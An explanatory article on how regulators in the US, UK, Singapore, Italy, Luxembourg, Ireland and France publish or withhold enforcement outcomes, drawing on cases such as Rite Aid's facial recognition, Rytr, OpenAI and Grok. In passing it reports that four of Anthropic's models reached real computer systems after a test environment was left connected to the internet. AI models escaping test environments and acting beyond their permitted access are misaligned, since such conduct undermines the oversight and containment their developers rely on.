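# Secret and published enforcement outcomes, and what the AI industry learns from failures

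## What an enforcement case produces and what can stay secret

An enforcement outcome is how a regulator's case against a firm ends. The regulator might close the case, send a warning, issue an order, impose a fine or win a court judgment. It might also accept an undertaking, which is the firm's formal promise to change its conduct, in place of a contested decision. Many cases end in a consent order, a binding order that the firm agrees to, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The remedy is whatever the firm must do or stop doing as a result, apart from paying money.

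Regulators vary in how much of this they disclose. Some release outcomes that identify the firm (named publication), some release the facts or lessons of a case without identifying the firm (anonymized publication), and some release nothing. The difference could matter a good deal for companies that build or use artificial intelligence, because their systems often fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. This applies both to a shop that buys face-matching software and to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether publicity makes such firms safer is not obvious, partly because "publishing a case" can mean several things.

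### From complaint to monitoring

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is a convenient guide because it has described its procedure in detail. Regulators elsewhere follow roughly similar stages but have different rules on publicity.

The FTC can open a case on its own initiative or in response to a complaint from the public, a request from Congress or another agency, or a referral from a court. Under the rules on *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FTC does not normally reveal who complained, and it does not act on purely private disputes.

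If the FTC investigates, it can pass a resolution that lets staff use legal compulsion. In consumer protection cases, staff then send a civil investigative demand, which requires the firm to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify. This stage produces most of the documents in a case, and the public ordinarily sees none of them. However, if a firm petitions the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, the petition and the ruling go on the public record, apart from any confidential parts. A firm that fights a demand may therefore reveal an investigation that would have stayed secret if the firm had complied. The FTC may also confirm an investigation that the firm has announced, or disclose one when it judges that the public interest requires it, according to a summary of its powers (FTC, 2025).

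If the FTC reviews the evidence and sees no need for corrective action, it closes the investigation. Its closing letters belong on the public record, according to *The public record* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations. But the rules also allow for firms that are never told a case is over, by letting them stop preserving documents after twelve months without word from staff. Some investigations can apparently end without leaving any outward trace. If the FTC instead has "reason to believe" that a firm is breaking or has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. This is a formal statement of charges, separate from the consumer complaint that may have prompted the investigation. "Reason to believe" is a threshold for bringing a case and falls well short of a ruling that the firm is guilty.

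The FTC can bring a case through its own process or go directly to a federal court. In the FTC's process, a firm that settles signs a consent agreement, and the FTC usually takes public comments on it for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. A firm that contests the charges gets a trial before an administrative law judge, who writes findings of fact and conclusions of law. A contested case therefore tends to leave a fuller legal record than a settled one, though settling is quicker for both sides.

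To allow monitoring, the order may require the firm to file compliance reports or hire outside assessors. A federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of the order. Compliance reports are in principle public records too, but the firm can request confidential treatment, and the FTC's General Counsel decides whether to grant it.

### Six pieces of information

By the end of a case a regulator may hold six pieces of information that it can publish or withhold separately:

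- that a case exists;
- the firm's name;
- the technical cause, meaning what in the system or the way people ran it produced the harm;
- the legal reasoning that connects those facts to a breach of the law;
- the remedy;
- the later compliance reports, which record whether the firm carried the remedy out.

A petition against an investigative demand reveals the firm's name and the existence of a case well before there is any remedy to publish. An anonymized bulletin might contain a thorough account of the cause without the firm's name, while a press release about a fine might include the name but little about the cause.

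The separation is imperfect in practice because the more precisely a regulator describes a failure, the easier it is to guess which firm failed, especially in an industry with only a few large ones.

### The Rite Aid case

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, a large American drugstore chain, used facial recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC (2023) described the system in a complaint it filed in federal court on 19 December 2023. Staff and vendors built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras captured customers' faces as they came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones, most often with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The employees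 generally could not see the score.

That filing made public both the existence of the case and the name of the firm. The FTC had been demanding documents from Rite Aid about its dealings with vendors since at least December 2022. It did not name the two vendors that supplied the facial recognition technology, and where it quoted a contract it replaced the supplier's name with "[VENDOR]". Bitzionis (2020), summarizing a Reuters investigation, had already identified them as FaceFirst and DeepCam. A retailer that read only the FTC's complaint, however, could not tell whether its own cameras ran on the same software.

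The FTC published a great deal about the technical cause. One watchlist image set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores within five days. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another image in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 percent of the chain's total for that period. More than 99 percent of the alerts from that image came from stores in or near Los Angeles. The FTC traced such errors to ordinary omissions. Rite Aid asked neither vendor for evidence of accuracy, even though the first vendor's contract expressly disclaimed accuracy. The company ran a pilot without counting false alarms. It regularly broke its own rules on image quality by enrolling blurry and badly lit pictures. Its policy required employees to record the result of every alert, but they recorded nothing for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Alerts with low confidence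 scores, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

The FTC's account does not give the threshold for an alert or the design of the matching software. It also could not give an overall error rate, because Rite Aid had no way to track one. The account mostly describes bad management, which is probably more useful to another retailer than the technical details would be, because any buyer can ask for test results or count mistakes during a pilot. An engineer trying to build a better matching system would learn much less from it.

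The legal reasoning is public but thin. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfair use of facial recognition, and separately with breaking a 2010 order on data security. It described the injuries at length, including employees stopping and searching an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. It covered the benefits in one sentence, which asserted that they did not outweigh the harm. Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and had only run a pilot in a limited number of stores. Because the parties settled, no judge decided who was right. Readers also cannot tell which failures would have been unlawful by themselves, so a retailer that tested its software carefully but trained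 its staff badly would not know whether it was breaking the law.

The FTC announced that Rite Aid would be banned from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and would have to delete the images and any algorithms that it or its vendors had developed from them. If the company later used another automated biometric system, it would have to notify the people it enrolled, answer complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The announcement lists no fine. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the court entered the settlement on 26 February 2024 and the FTC replaced the 2010 order on 5 March.

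The public knew least about the compliance reports. The FTC had issued the 2010 order after television stations and other media found customers' records in open dumpsters behind Rite Aid pharmacies. The order required an independent assessment of the company's data security every two years for twenty years. Rite Aid had to send the FTC only the first assessment. It kept the later ones and had to produce them within ten days if the FTC asked. By January 2020 one assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had told Rite Aid that the company was not consistently rechecking its vendors' security. By January 2022 another, Protiviti, had reported the same problem and several more. The FTC disclosed these findings in its 2023 complaint, almost four years after the earliest of them. It attached the 2010 order to the complaint but not the assessments.

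Even a freedom of information request may not reveal the substance of such reports. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook planned to go to court to block the release of information from privacy reviews it had submitted to the FTC. When the FTC released a 57-page Facebook compliance report, it blacked out more than half, according to Global Data Review's *FTC ripped for blacking out Facebook's privacy report*. In a separate 230-page assessment, the independent assessor found "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's privacy program, but MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* notes that the full explanation of them was redacted. The redactions kept other companies from learning what Facebook's problem was.

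Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide*, 2025), less than two years into the ban, so nobody will see whether it could have run a biometric system safely under the new rules.

### Incident reports and private settlements

In an incident report, a firm tells someone what went wrong. Unlike an enforcement outcome, a report does not require anyone to have decided that the firm broke a rule. An AI incident is an event in which a system caused harm or took a dangerous or unauthorized action, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A firm can report either one to a regulator, a supplier, a competitor or the public. Rite Aid made at least one informal report of this kind, when an executive told a vendor that an image uploaded earlier that day had caused "dozens of false alerts". The vendor might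 have been able to act on this information, but the public learned of the episode only years later, through the FTC's complaint.

A private lawsuit settlement involves no regulator. A customer whom a store falsely accused of theft might sue, accept a payment and drop the claim. The two sides can often keep the terms secret, and they have no particular reason to establish the technical cause or protect the next customer. A single failure can lead to an incident report, a private settlement and an enforcement outcome, each leaving different documents with different people.

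### Three effects of one publication

Regulators usually hope that a published case will change how other firms behave. When a sanction affects firms that did not receive it, the effect is general deterrence: a supermarket chain reads about the Rite Aid ban and drops its own plans for facial recognition because it fears the same treatment. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2023) hoped for this when its director said the case "should send a clear message to other companies". (Specific deterrence is the effect on the sanctioned firm itself. If the FTC's charges are right, the 2010 order did not achieve much of it.)

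Vicarious learning means changing a practice as a result of studying another firm's failure. Here the supermarket keeps its plan but counts false alarms during the pilot, because it has read that Rite Aid did not count them.

Compliance theater consists of policies, audits and reports that show compliance without reducing the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Facebook's 2017 privacy assessment is a plausible example. In it, PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy, pointed out that the firm Cambridge Analytica had already harvested the data of 87 million users when PwC wrote this. The timing alone does not prove that the controls were failing in the period PwC examined. But a congressional staffer told MLex (*FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*) that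 such assessments check whether new employees sit through a training session, not whether they then follow the rules.

One publication can produce all of these effects because readers take different things from it. On its business blog, the FTC told companies considering similar systems to "take note" and went through Rite Aid's failures one by one. Lawyers at Cooley called the settlement both a strong warning and a roadmap. Even within one company, an executive who reads about the ban may cancel a project, an engineer who reads about the blurry images may set a minimum image quality, and a compliance officer who reads the list of required assessments and certifications may commission matching documents while the cameras operate as before.

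It is also hard to know whether press coverage or the published enforcement outcome changed companies' behavior. Rite Aid's internal case for expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance", and according to the FTC the company stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Fortune (2023) also attributes the decision to the Reuters investigation of July 2020. Rite Aid says it had stopped before the FTC's investigation of the technology began. The clearest change of behavior therefore came more than three years before the enforcement outcome, and a retailer that abandoned facial recognition after 2020 might have been reacting to the press coverage or to the enforcement.

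It is therefore more useful to ask which information must reach whom for other firms to become safer than to ask whether regulators should publish. The firm's name and the remedy may be enough to frighten a board of directors. An engineer could use the technical cause without knowing the name, and might get it sooner through a confidential channel. A vendor needs to know that the faulty product was its own. Without the later compliance reports, hardly anyone outside can tell a working safeguard from a well-written policy.

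## Regulators that publish outcomes by default

Some regulators name the firm and publish their reasons by default once a case is over. They include the FTC, the UK's financial conduct regulator, and the data protection authorities of the United Kingdom, Singapore and Italy. But the default mostly covers the end of a case. Investigations tend to run in private, many close without an order, and little becomes public about what the firm does afterwards. Courts and later officials can also undo a published outcome, as they have in two cases against makers of generative AI.

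### An FTC investigation in progress

When the FTC studies an industry, it often announces the study and names the firms that must provide information. In January 2024 it announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about chatbots and children. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that such orders allow the FTC to conduct broad studies without a specific enforcement action. Naming the recipients does them little harm because the orders don't accuse them of wrongdoing. The FTC is normally much more guarded about civil investigative demands, which suggest that staff suspect a breach.

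The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became known anyway, through a series of press reports. The agency began it in the summer of 2026, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on 30 September. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which the press usually calls subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) described them the next morning, relying on an unnamed source. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and declined further comment, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026)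 reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

Anthropic revealed a little more because it was about to sell shares to the public, and US securities law requires companies to warn investors about material legal risks. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed the FTC's demand and listed its subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching to investors, the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but that the FTC's spokesperson gave no details.

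By the end of October, anyone could find out that the case existed, which two companies had received subpoenas, and roughly what the FTC was asking about. The public did not have the text of the demands, a list of the incidents that interested the staff, or the legal theory. Of these, the legal theory matters most to other developers, because the FTC can act against either deception or unfairness. If it believes that a company exaggerated its safeguards, other firms need to check their marketing, but if it believes that weak safeguards are unfair in themselves, every developer with similar safeguards could face the same claim, however modestly it describes them.

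Leaks occasionally reveal more. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page FTC demand to OpenAI about ChatGPT, so readers could see the FTC's questions. An engineer could also learn more about technical causes from Anthropic's prospectus than from anything the FTC released in October 2026. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had reached real computer systems after an error left a test environment connected to the internet. The FTC has not said whether it is looking at that episode.

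The investigation could also end quietly, with or without a closing letter. These letters tend to be short, and the FTC usually adds that closing an investigation does not mean the firm obeyed the law. A reader may learn the firm's name and the subject, but little about the cause.

### The Rytr order

The FTC takes public comments on its settlements, so outsiders can read the charges, the remedy and any dissents before an order becomes final. The case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, shows that this disclosure can be very informative without resolving much.

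One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake ones. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* summarizes these charges. The FTC published the complaint on 25 September 2024, along with dissents from Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, and made the order final on 16 December. Rytr admitted no liability but agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials. It also took on the recordkeeping and reporting duties typical of FTC settlements, as JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* notes.

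The order lasted about a year. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By then Ferguson was chairman. He and Mark Meador were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission, as Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported.

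The commissioners gave their reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. The commissioners identified three situations in which courts and the FTC have accepted that theory:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

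The commissioners found that Rytr's case fitted none of them. The complaint did not allege that any customer had published a false review, and it acknowledged that people could use the tool to draft honest ones. They also rejected the unfairness charge, because the original complaint offered no evidence of likely injury and none for its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

Without any new facts, the 2025 commissioners read the same allegations as the 2024 majority and reached the opposite conclusion. No judge ruled on either reading. No one in the proceeding had a reason to defend the order, since Rytr agreed to its removal and waived its right to formal notice and thirty days to reply.

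The published file is still fairly useful to an engineer at another company, who can learn from it what the tool did, what the FTC wanted stopped, and two rival views of the law. But it is a poor guide to what is allowed. A developer that removed its own review generator in January 2025 could have restored it a year later, and a future commission might return to the 2024 view. Rytr's reporting duties also ended when the FTC set aside the whole order, so there will be no later compliance reports to show whether the ban reduced fake reviews. Even when an order survives, outsiders usually get such reports only on request and in redacted form, as with Facebook's privacy assessment.

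### Reprimands and investigations in the United Kingdom

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can issue a reprimand, a formal finding that an organization broke the law, without a fine. In late 2022 the ICO began publishing its reprimands, including those issued since January of that year, unless it had a good reason not to. Earlier in 2022 it had decided to fine public bodies less often because it believed such fines mainly take money from public services. For many public bodies, publicity therefore partly replaced fines.

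The ICO reviewed this approach after two years and reported in December 2024 that public bodies saw published reprimands as an effective deterrent, mainly because of reputational damage and the possible loss of public trust. Reprimands also helped to get the attention of senior leaders. This finding is based on organizations' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a fall in breaches would be. The review also found limited awareness of the approach outside central government, and the favorable finding cannot apply to organizations that had never heard of it.

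How much an engineer can learn from a reprimand depends on the failure. In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had used facial recognition to take canteen payments. The school had not assessed the risks beforehand and had relied on parents to opt their children out. Another school could apply the remedy by assessing the risks first and asking for consent. An engineer would learn almost nothing about the face-matching software, because the ICO was concerned with how the school had introduced it.

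The ICO sometimes announces a case before deciding it. In October 2023 it announced a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over the risk assessment for My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app. Snap revised the assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO concluded that the new version complied with the law. The ICO later published its decision, so other developers could see in some detail how a regulator judged a chatbot risk assessment. But Snap had been publicly accused for seven months, and the ICO never issued a final enforcement notice.

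The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, publishes "final notices" naming those it fines, which can be quite technical. In December 2022, it and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, fined the bank TSB a total of £48.65 million over a failed move to a new computer system. The FCA's notice covers planning, testing and oversight of the main supplier in enough detail for another bank to compare with its own project. But the notice came out more than four and a half years after the move failed in April 2018.

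The FCA tried to shorten that kind of delay. It normally names a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to do so whenever it judged that naming was in the public interest. Financial firms, politicians and a House of Lords committee objected, partly because many FCA investigations end without action. The FCA first offered to give firms more notice before an announcement and to give more weight to the harm it might do them. In March 2025 it dropped the proposal and kept the exceptional circumstances test. It went ahead with narrower measures, including confirming investigations that others have already made public, naming some firms suspected of operating without authorization, and describing what it is investigating without naming anyone.

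### Decisions and undertakings in Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) publishes its decisions under the firm's name, usually with a full account of the facts. In 2019 it fined SingHealth, a group of public hospitals, S$250,000 and SingHealth's IT provider, IHiS, S$750,000 after intruders copied the records of about 1.5 million patients. The PDPC described in its decision how the intruders moved from an infected workstation to the patient database. It also named the provider, whereas the FTC withheld the names of Rite Aid's vendors.

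The PDPC also publishes undertakings, which it can accept in place of a full investigation when a firm already has a credible plan to fix the problem. A typical entry has a short description of the incident and a longer list of repairs, such as turning on multi-factor authentication or changing how staff test new code. It often ends with a brief statement that the PDPC has checked and found that the firm kept its promises, information that most other regulators leave out.

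This faster process leaves out the legal reasoning. The PDPC makes no finding of breach when it accepts an undertaking, so a reader can see what the firm fixed but not whether the law required it. The PDPC can also drop less serious cases without publishing a decision. An engineer who reads the whole collection would therefore learn more about serious breaches than about small failures, even if small failures are more common.

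### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered several changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media. In December 2024 it announced a 15 million euro fine against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

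The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, giving users inadequate privacy information, having no age checks, and failing to run the campaign. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, which OpenAI would have had to pay for. The campaign would have covered the subject of the case, and the Garante would have approved its content in advance.

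OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), though a copy remained on an Italian banking law site. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision.

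The reason was jurisdiction. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company deals on cross-border matters with the authority of the EU country where it has its main or only establishment. Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally brought charges and almost nine months before it decided them. The Garante sent only the continuing violations to Ireland, arguing that it could still punish those completed before the recognition. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. She held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority whatever the type of violation. She did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds, so the court did not rule on whether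 the company had broken the law.

It is unclear who can now decide that. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's article *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland has power over conduct from before February 2024. If they are right, no authority may be able to judge the launch of ChatGPT. Their argument appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, which also notes that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation as of June 2026. There seem to be no reports of an appeal since.

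Engineers had little reason to wait for the Garante's decision. On 24 March 2023, four days after the breach, OpenAI published its own account, which traced the leak to a bug in the open-source library redis-py. The Garante's charge about the breach concerned the missing notification, not the bug. Its decision was more useful to lawyers and product managers, who could read what one authority expected on training data, privacy notices and age checks. The Garante has named other AI companies too. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that it fined the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI 158,000 euros.

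Across these systems, an engineer at another firm could typically read the following:

| Outcome | Existence of the case | Firm's name | Technical cause | Legal reasoning | Remedy | Later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No | None so far | None so far |
| FTC consent order | Yes | Yes | Often, as allegations | Brief | Yes | On request, often redacted |
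| ICO reprimand | Yes | Yes | Brief | Yes | Recommendations | Rarely |
| FCA final notice | Yes | Yes | Often detailed | Yes | Often only a fine | Rarely |
| PDPC decision | Yes | Yes | Often detailed | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| PDPC undertaking | Yes | Yes | Brief | Little | Detailed | Often a sentence |
| Garante decision on OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but annulled | Yes, but annulled | None |

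### Whether to name, and when

One argument for publication is that it makes regulators accountable as well as firms. Anyone who read the Rytr dissents in September 2024 could see the weak points in the case more than a year before the FTC accepted them. Christakis and Monga could point out the gap in European enforcement because the judge's reasons were public. Regulators that work in private can bring weak cases, or drop strong ones, with little risk that anyone will notice.

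Publication also gives firms fair notice of what the law requires. European authorities have changed AI companies' behavior without issuing final decisions. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plans to train models on public posts after talks with the Irish authority. But Cross-Border Data Forum distinguishes such pressure from formal enforcement, which sets precedents and clarifies the rules for the wider market. It counts the Garante's decision as the only final one in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched. That decision was annulled, so a new developer has plenty of official guidance but no final ruling on whether OpenAI's conduct was lawful.

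Publishing outcomes also helps keep enforcement consistent. The same article questions the size of OpenAI's fine by comparing it with Clearview AI's 20 million euro fine for mass biometric surveillance. Nobody could make that comparison, or use it in an appeal, if the penalties were secret. Ferguson also relied on earlier published cases when he argued that the Rytr complaint departed from precedent.

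The main objection is that naming a firm punishes it before anyone has settled whether it is guilty. Customers and investors may treat an investigation as a verdict, and a later closing letter will not get the same attention. This risk was acute for Anthropic because the FTC confirmed its demand for testimony while the company was trying to sell shares. The objection was enough to defeat the FCA's proposal.

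A final decision weakens the objection but does not remove it. Rytr agreed to a public order, and a year later the FTC concluded that the complaint had never described a violation. Courts also overturn contested penalties fairly often. According to PPC Land, authorities have announced 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines since May 2018, and firms have overturned or are still contesting about 2.8 billion of that. The 2.8 billion figure overstates the extent of mistaken accusations, since some firms will lose their appeals and a court can annul a fine without clearing the firm. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court struck down Amazon's 746 million euro fine but largely upheld the finding that the company had broken the law.

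The objection is therefore strongest against naming firms early, and much weaker against publishing a technical cause early. An engineer who wants to avoid a failure needs to know its cause within weeks, long before any verdict. The FCA's plan to describe investigations without naming firms is an attempt to publish early while protecting them, and it may work in an industry with thousands of firms. But there are so few frontier developers that an anonymous FTC bulletin in October 2026 about AI models escaping from their test environments would have let most readers narrow the source to a few companies.

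## Regulators that settle cases confidentially or without names

Other regulators keep cases private by default and publish them only when something specifically allows it. Officials in Luxembourg have a legal duty of secrecy. In Ireland, many complaints end in a settlement between the complainant and the firm. French law treats publicity as a separate penalty, and Japanese and Chinese regulators work mostly through informal warnings. Luxembourg, Ireland and France all apply the GDPR, the same law that the Garante applied to OpenAI.

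### Professional secrecy in Luxembourg

Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, so the country's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) leads cases about the company's use of data across the EU. On 15 July 2021 the CNPD fined Amazon 746 million euros, by far the largest GDPR fine up to then, but did not announce it. The public found out two weeks later because Amazon reported the fine in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to Silicon Republic. Anthropic's prospectus similarly revealed the FTC's demand.

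The CNPD then put out a short statement, CNPD's *Decision regarding Amazon Europe Core S.à r.l* (2021). It confirmed that it had made a decision about Amazon, and explained that it could do so because Amazon had already disclosed the fine. It gave no details and cited two articles of Luxembourg's data protection act:

- Article 42 makes it a crime for current or former CNPD staff to disclose confidential information from their work, except in a summary that does not identify the firm.
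- Article 52 lets the CNPD order a firm to pay for publication of the decision against it. The firm must first have no appeals left, and publication must not risk disproportionate damage. The CNPD regards full publication as an additional sanction.

The CNPD can satisfy Article 42 for most firms by removing the name, and it has published decisions about an unidentified "Company A". Removing Amazon's name would hardly have worked, because almost all readers would have recognized the company from a description of its advertising business.

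Other companies therefore knew whom the CNPD had fined and how much, but not why. The law firm Hunton (2021) had to infer from press reports and Amazon's own statements that the case was about targeted advertising. A year later, according to an item in Compliance Week's *All Luxembourg National Commission for Data Protection articles*, details of the decision and the original complaint were still "sketchy". A company that relied on the same legal argument as Amazon could not tell that the CNPD had rejected it.

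The courts eventually supplied the reasons. In March 2025 a tribunal upheld the decision and released its ruling, although the CNPD (2025) said that professional secrecy still prevented it from commenting. On 12 March 2026 a higher court annulled the fine but upheld the main findings, which the CNPD (2026) explained in a much fuller statement. Amazon had justified its advertising by citing "legitimate interests", which under the GDPR let a company use personal data without consent if people's own interests and rights do not outweigh the company's. The judges agreed with the CNPD that this did not cover Amazon's practices, and that Amazon had not informed users properly. They annulled the fine because later EU case law requires the CNPD to consider whether Amazon was negligent. The CNPD must now reconsider the penalty.

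Amazon said the court had "recognized our position". It also complained that the GDPR had come into force "without clear guidance" on how to show customers relevant advertising. The complaint has some merit, but the CNPD's reasoning, which would have been useful guidance for every other advertiser, stayed private for more than three and a half years. If the CNPD imposes a new fine, Amazon can presumably appeal again, and the wait for the full decision may start over.

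Luxembourg's ordinary cases probably stay secret much more often. In 2025 the CNPD took seven corrective measures, including six fines of 1,277 to 175,000 euros, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). Fines that small are unlikely to appear in a securities filing.

### Amicable resolutions and section 26A in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU data protection regulator for many of the largest technology companies, including Meta, Google and now OpenAI. It normally publishes the results of its big inquiries and names the company, as it did when it fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in May 2023. Most complaints never lead to an inquiry of that kind.

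Under section 109 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the DPC can help a complainant and a firm reach an amicable resolution. If they succeed, the law treats the complaint as withdrawn, and the DPC makes no finding. Suppose a user asks a social network for a copy of their data, hears nothing, and complains. The network then sends the data, and the case ends. This is quick and gives the user what they wanted, but nobody outside learns whether the network ignored other requests, and the network has not promised to treat the next user differently. The DPC publishes selected case studies of such complaints, generally without naming the firm.

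A second device, section 26A, has applied since July 2023. It covers information that the DPC gives to other people during a case. The DPC may, for example, need to show a complainant a draft decision or the firm's account of how its system works. It can now send the complainant a written notice that identifies the confidential parts and orders them not to pass these on. The text, which is in the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), allows this on three grounds:

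- the information is commercially sensitive;
- someone gave it in confidence, and disclosure would probably make people less willing to give the DPC information it needs;
- disclosure could reasonably be expected to make the DPC's work less effective.

Anyone who disobeys commits an offence and can be fined. Secrecy on the third ground ends when the DPC finishes the relevant work, but the section sets no end date for the other two grounds.

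The privacy group noyb (2023), which has brought many complaints against technology companies, warned that the provision would "largely criminalise debates and criticism" about the DPC. In parliament, an opposition member called it an "easily abusable" way to stifle democratic oversight (Oireachtas, 2023). The law firm McCann FitzGerald argued in *Never mind the hyperbolics* that critics had misread the provision and that the DPC had gained no general power to gag people. The wording supports the firm's reading. A minister also told parliament that complainants could still talk about their complaints and that the press could still report on them (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2023).

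Even on this narrow reading, section 26A can cover draft findings and a firm's technical explanations. Engineers at other firms would learn far more from these than from knowing that someone had complained.

### The Grok undertaking

Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, the social network X used public posts by its European users to train its chatbot, Grok. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) first raised its concerns in private. It later told the High Court that X had refused to stop using the data or to delay the next version of Grok. On 8 August it applied for an urgent order under section 134 of the Data Protection Act, a power it had never used before. The same day, the DPC announced in *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) that X had agreed to suspend its use of the data.

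On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent and the judge struck out the case. X promised to delete the posts it had collected for training Grok in those three months and not to use them again, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). X's lawyer said it had already deleted them.

Outsiders learned a fair amount because the dispute reached a courtroom. The Data Protection Commission (2024) quoted the judge's remark that X had introduced extra protections only months after it began using the posts, and had not extended them to all users at once. Other developers can learn from this to have protections working for everyone before training starts.

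X said that it had complied with the GDPR throughout, but the court did not rule on that claim. The undertaking, as the newspaper described it, also did not cover models that X had already trained on the posts. A TechCrunch article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that ordering a company to delete such models would be a further step for privacy regulators. The FTC had taken that step with Rite Aid, which had to delete algorithms as well as images. Competitors could see from X's case that the DPC was prepared to go to court, but not whether training on public posts was lawful.

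The DPC seems to have recognized the gap. On the day the case ended, it asked the European Data Protection Board for a general opinion on personal data in AI models. The Board's opinion, published in December 2024, set out principles for the whole industry without judging any company. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, so the undertaking had removed the immediate problem without settling whether X had broken the law.

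### Publicity as a separate penalty in France

When France's data protection authority, the CNIL, sanctions a firm, it decides separately whether to tell the public. Its flow chart, *les procédures de sanction*, divides decisions into public and non-public ones. In the ordinary procedure, which can lead to the GDPR's largest fines, a panel called the restricted committee decides whether to publish. If the committee decides to publish, the decision appears online with the firm's name, which the CNIL usually removes after two years.

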